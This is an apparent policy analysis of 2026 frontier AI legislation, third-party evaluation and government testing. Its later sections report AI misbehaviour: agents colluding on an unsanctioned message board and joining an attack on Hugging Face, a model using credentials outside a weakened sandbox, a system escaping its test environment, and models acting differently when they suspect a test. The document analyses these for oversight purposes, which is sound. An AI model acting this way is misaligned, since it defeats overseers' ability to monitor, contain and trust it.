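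The two bills also differ on who can suspend a model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could do so directly, through a provisional order that expires after 45 days. Anthropic's draft also allows a 45-day suspension, but a judge has to order it. The difference might matter little in a slow emergency, but in a fast one people would keep using the model while the department prepared its petition.

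Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objects that it requires the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public would be harmed without one. A judge might well consider that anyway, since it would be the subject of the petition. Calvin's more serious objection is that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. He concludes that the draft probably makes a blocking order harder to get than it is under existing law. How much harder depends on how readily a state court would grant such an order today, which is uncertain.

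Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that only another act of Congress could strengthen the draft's rules. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the bill would also displace the state laws. Hashim finds this indefensible in a company that expects AI to advance as fast as Anthropic does. In 2024 Anthropic defended a minimal law by arguing that rules are easier to add than to remove, but this draft would have made them hard to add.

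Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more afraid of rules enforced against itself than of a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. The main practical complaint in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz 2026) is about timing. Mowshowitz wants officials to take a suspect model down first and argue about it in court afterwards, because some failures of frontier AI might be irreversible. Mowshowitz also points out that the lab picks the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

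### The defence, and the promised revision

Anthropic had reason to fear an official who could halt a model. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model on 12 June 2026, ten days after an executive order had disclaimed any licensing of new models. Even Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and must be protected from abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even there an official can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the other side.

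The fear of abuse justifies quick judicial review and may justify requiring a judge's approval in advance, but it explains the evaluator rules less well. A hostile administration could misuse a licensing system by licensing only its friends, so Anthropic might have had some reason to avoid one. But a common fund would give officials no say over whether a model stays available, and the draft still lets the developer pay its evaluator.

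Cimino's other answers were partly about what Congress might pass. The damage threshold came directly from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit it. Some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states entirely free. Cimino added that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's newest ideas were not yet ready to become law. Mowshowitz was unimpressed because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

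Hashim, one of the draft's critics, credits it with better provisions on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act has, and with ways of handling models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. The last two are among the risks that worry Anthropic most.

Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on preemption, which is when federal law overrides state laws. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026.

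On 30 November Amodei (2026) instead published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five principles for legislation that depart from the October draft on most of the points its critics had attacked. According to the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or third parties that they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release. An agency could also hold back a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent. Amodei still wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Amodei now writes that any federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can build on, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier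 Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a severe critic of the October draft, strongly agrees with both positions.

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Amodei calls the five principles only an early outline. A congressional office that wants Anthropic's ideas as a bill still has only the September draft, which provides for self-certified evaluators and a petition to a court.

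## What governments and independent evaluators have done since

Legislators took up third-party testing before Anthropic had settled its position. Since 2024, the EU, several American states and a small group in Congress have each had to decide whether to require developers to let outsiders evaluate their models, and most have hesitated.

### Does the law require outside testing?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them but lets them do the work themselves. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to particular measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, explains that signatories must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to an existing one considered safe enough or the company cannot find adequate experts. A developer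 that improves its models in small steps might claim the first exception repeatedly, even though the steps add up. The second resembles the condition Anthropic attached to its own proposed mandate in 2023. Companies still complained that the code went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework".

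California and New York both came close to requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act included the requirement in its first version, and legislators added it to California's SB 53 in July 2025. CSIS found that both bills lost it before becoming law, amid opposition from industry. Developers must instead disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, which leaves them a lot of discretion. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

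Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which makes developers hire outside auditors who must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock considers this well designed for a state law but too vague to guarantee useful audits. Because the developer pays the auditor and the law gives no state agency explicit power to write more detailed rules, Bullock expects the same race to the bottom as under Anthropic's draft bill.

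| Rule | Does it require outside evaluation? | Of whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Signatories whose models reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the EU designates | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | No, only disclosure of whether the developer used it | Developers with models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Disclosure since January 2026 |
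| New York, RAISE Act | No, as in California | As in California | No outside evaluation to start |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, an audit | Frontier developers | Not yet in effect in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill), audit | Yes, every year | "Large" developers | One year after enactment |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Yes, with a report at least every six months | "Very large" developers | One year after the government licenses the first available evaluator |

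The compute thresholds depend on figures that outsiders rarely have. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. All three had come out by mid-2025, so the list is probably short more because developers disclose little than because the laws cover few models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wanted Congress to override state AI laws, spent months looking for a Democratic partner on a federal bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her decision. In early June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which traded federal oversight of frontier developers for a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption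 of state laws*, 2026).

Hardly anyone liked the terms. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that the draft would do more harm than good because it might displace far more than the three states' frontier AI laws. Bullock would have accepted federal audits and disclosure rules that replaced only their state equivalents.

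In July the sponsors moved much closer to that. On the 23rd they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors from both parties. One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed out in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The new bill preempts less state law. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, it displaces state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but leaves consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act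 Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two levels of outside scrutiny for developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A "large" developer, which has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor may find that the company skipped a test it had promised, but need not judge the test's quality. A "very large" developer, which has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, must also hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The evaluator gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so the developer can't edit it first.

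The bill also contains something close to a pass mark, which the 2024 essay lacked. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, if a hypothetical model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, which the benefits of a popular model would easily exceed. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, and it would be much less obvious that the benefits exceeded it. Evaluators probably couldn't determine which of those two probabilities is right with any existing test.

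The bill also does not fully settle what happens when a developer falls short. The evaluator recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. Later regulations would determine when corrections are compulsory. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if a catastrophic risk were imminent. The bill shields licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed. That may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it also removes a reason for them to be strict, which the threat of losing their licence would have to replace.

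Another weakness is that the department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models unless Congress amended it.

Even if the bill passed quickly, evaluations would be slow to follow. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first evaluator three months after that, the very large developers could wait until autumn 2028 to retain one, and the first report might arrive in spring 2029.

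A quick vote on the bill is unlikely. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported the same month that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), which would put Trahan in the majority.

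### Have governments built the capacity to test?

Governments made more progress on testing through agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test was close to the practice run that Anthropic had asked for eight months earlier.

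The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CSIS treats the new name, like the British one, as a sign that governments had moved away from talking about safety. But the testing continued, and by June 2026 CAISI had added pre-release agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British institute was still testing unreleased Claude models that autumn.

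The White House considered compulsory review of AI models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that officials were studying an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up a voluntary programme under which companies can give the government early access to their models. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the evaluation of the models' hacking abilities.

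A voluntary programme can still build expertise, which Bullock considers the best reason to legislate early. If AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years, the federal government will need technical staff and experience of writing such rules, and it can't acquire them in a few months. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what senators had sought for its predecessor in early 2024. But money would not guarantee effort, and Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to supervise evaluators.

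### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, without using any of these mechanisms, the government issued an export-control directive forbidding Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline. Bullock writes that the order in practice required Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public entirely, presumably because the company had no ready way to check every user's nationality.

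A vulnerability had prompted the order, and people disagreed about how serious it was. Bullock therefore does not say whether the government was right to act, but objects to how it acted. Officials were apparently taken by surprise. They used powers designed for other purposes, on questionable legal grounds, and gave Anthropic no due process. By November Anthropic had introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as successors to the two models, so the directive did not keep the company out of the market for long.

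This was the kind of hasty reaction Anthropic had warned about in the essay, and it came before any catastrophe. A nationality rule is also a crude response to a security flaw, since an American can exploit the flaw as easily as a foreigner. Anthropic was itself harmed by the lack of a proper procedure.

The episode gives less support to the essay's remedy. The US government already had a testing body, which had an agreement with Anthropic. But it had no law setting out what test results would justify withdrawing a model, who would decide, or what the developer must fix to get it back. Two years of practice had not answered those questions, and when officials became alarmed, they used their existing powers.

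### Can outsiders test well and report freely?

The Alignment Research Center team that had relied heavily on Anthropic's staff to test Claude later became METR, an independent non-profit. METR gained much more access to Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

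OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Outside evaluators should catch errors like this, because readers of the report could not check it themselves. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing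 that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models, so METR may not have caused the change.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would be useful to every competitor, including careless ones. But a company that merely wanted to protect its commercial secrets would give the same reason, and the public can't tell which motive Anthropic had. Readers must largely take METR's conclusion on trust, though that is still better than trusting Anthropic about itself.

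Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could narrow this gap by demanding an evaluator's unredacted report and deciding whether the developer had hidden too much. No one has that power over the current arrangements. Bank examiners also have legal authority to inspect banks, whereas METR has access to Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Access by invitation can still produce valuable work after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, probably the incident that alarmed Houchin. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a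 policy on isolating its agents would have missed this.

### Do the tests measure behaviour in real use?

Some models now often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

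Such a test is informative only if the model would act the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 10% of real tasks. All of these figures except the 96% are invented.

| Invented example: 1,000 cases each | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model is suspicious | 960 | 100 |
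| Misbehaviour in those cases | about 1 | about 0.1 |
| Cases in which it suspects nothing | 40 | 900 |
| Misbehaviour in those cases | 2 | 45 |
| Total rate of misbehaviour | about 0.3% | about 4.5% |

The evaluator would report a rate about fifteen times too low even if they ran the test correctly. Running more identical test cases would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

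The British figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing so, and even if it does believe so, it may not change what it does. A model that was equally suspicious in real use would behave equally well there while the suspicion lasted. But a test that finds no bad behavior can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

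Anthropic's own results show how hard it is to judge progress when a model may suspect it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore be an effect of the test. However, another Claude model, Opus 5.5, used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of scenarios while voicing suspicion less often, which is evidence against that explanation.

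Evaluators can investigate further by building tests out of real tasks, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, or by studying records of how people use it. With white-box access, they can also look for the internal signals that accompany the model's suspicion of a test, suppress them, and see whether it behaves worse. The most useful of these methods require customer records or the model's parameters, which an outside evaluator can get only from the developer.
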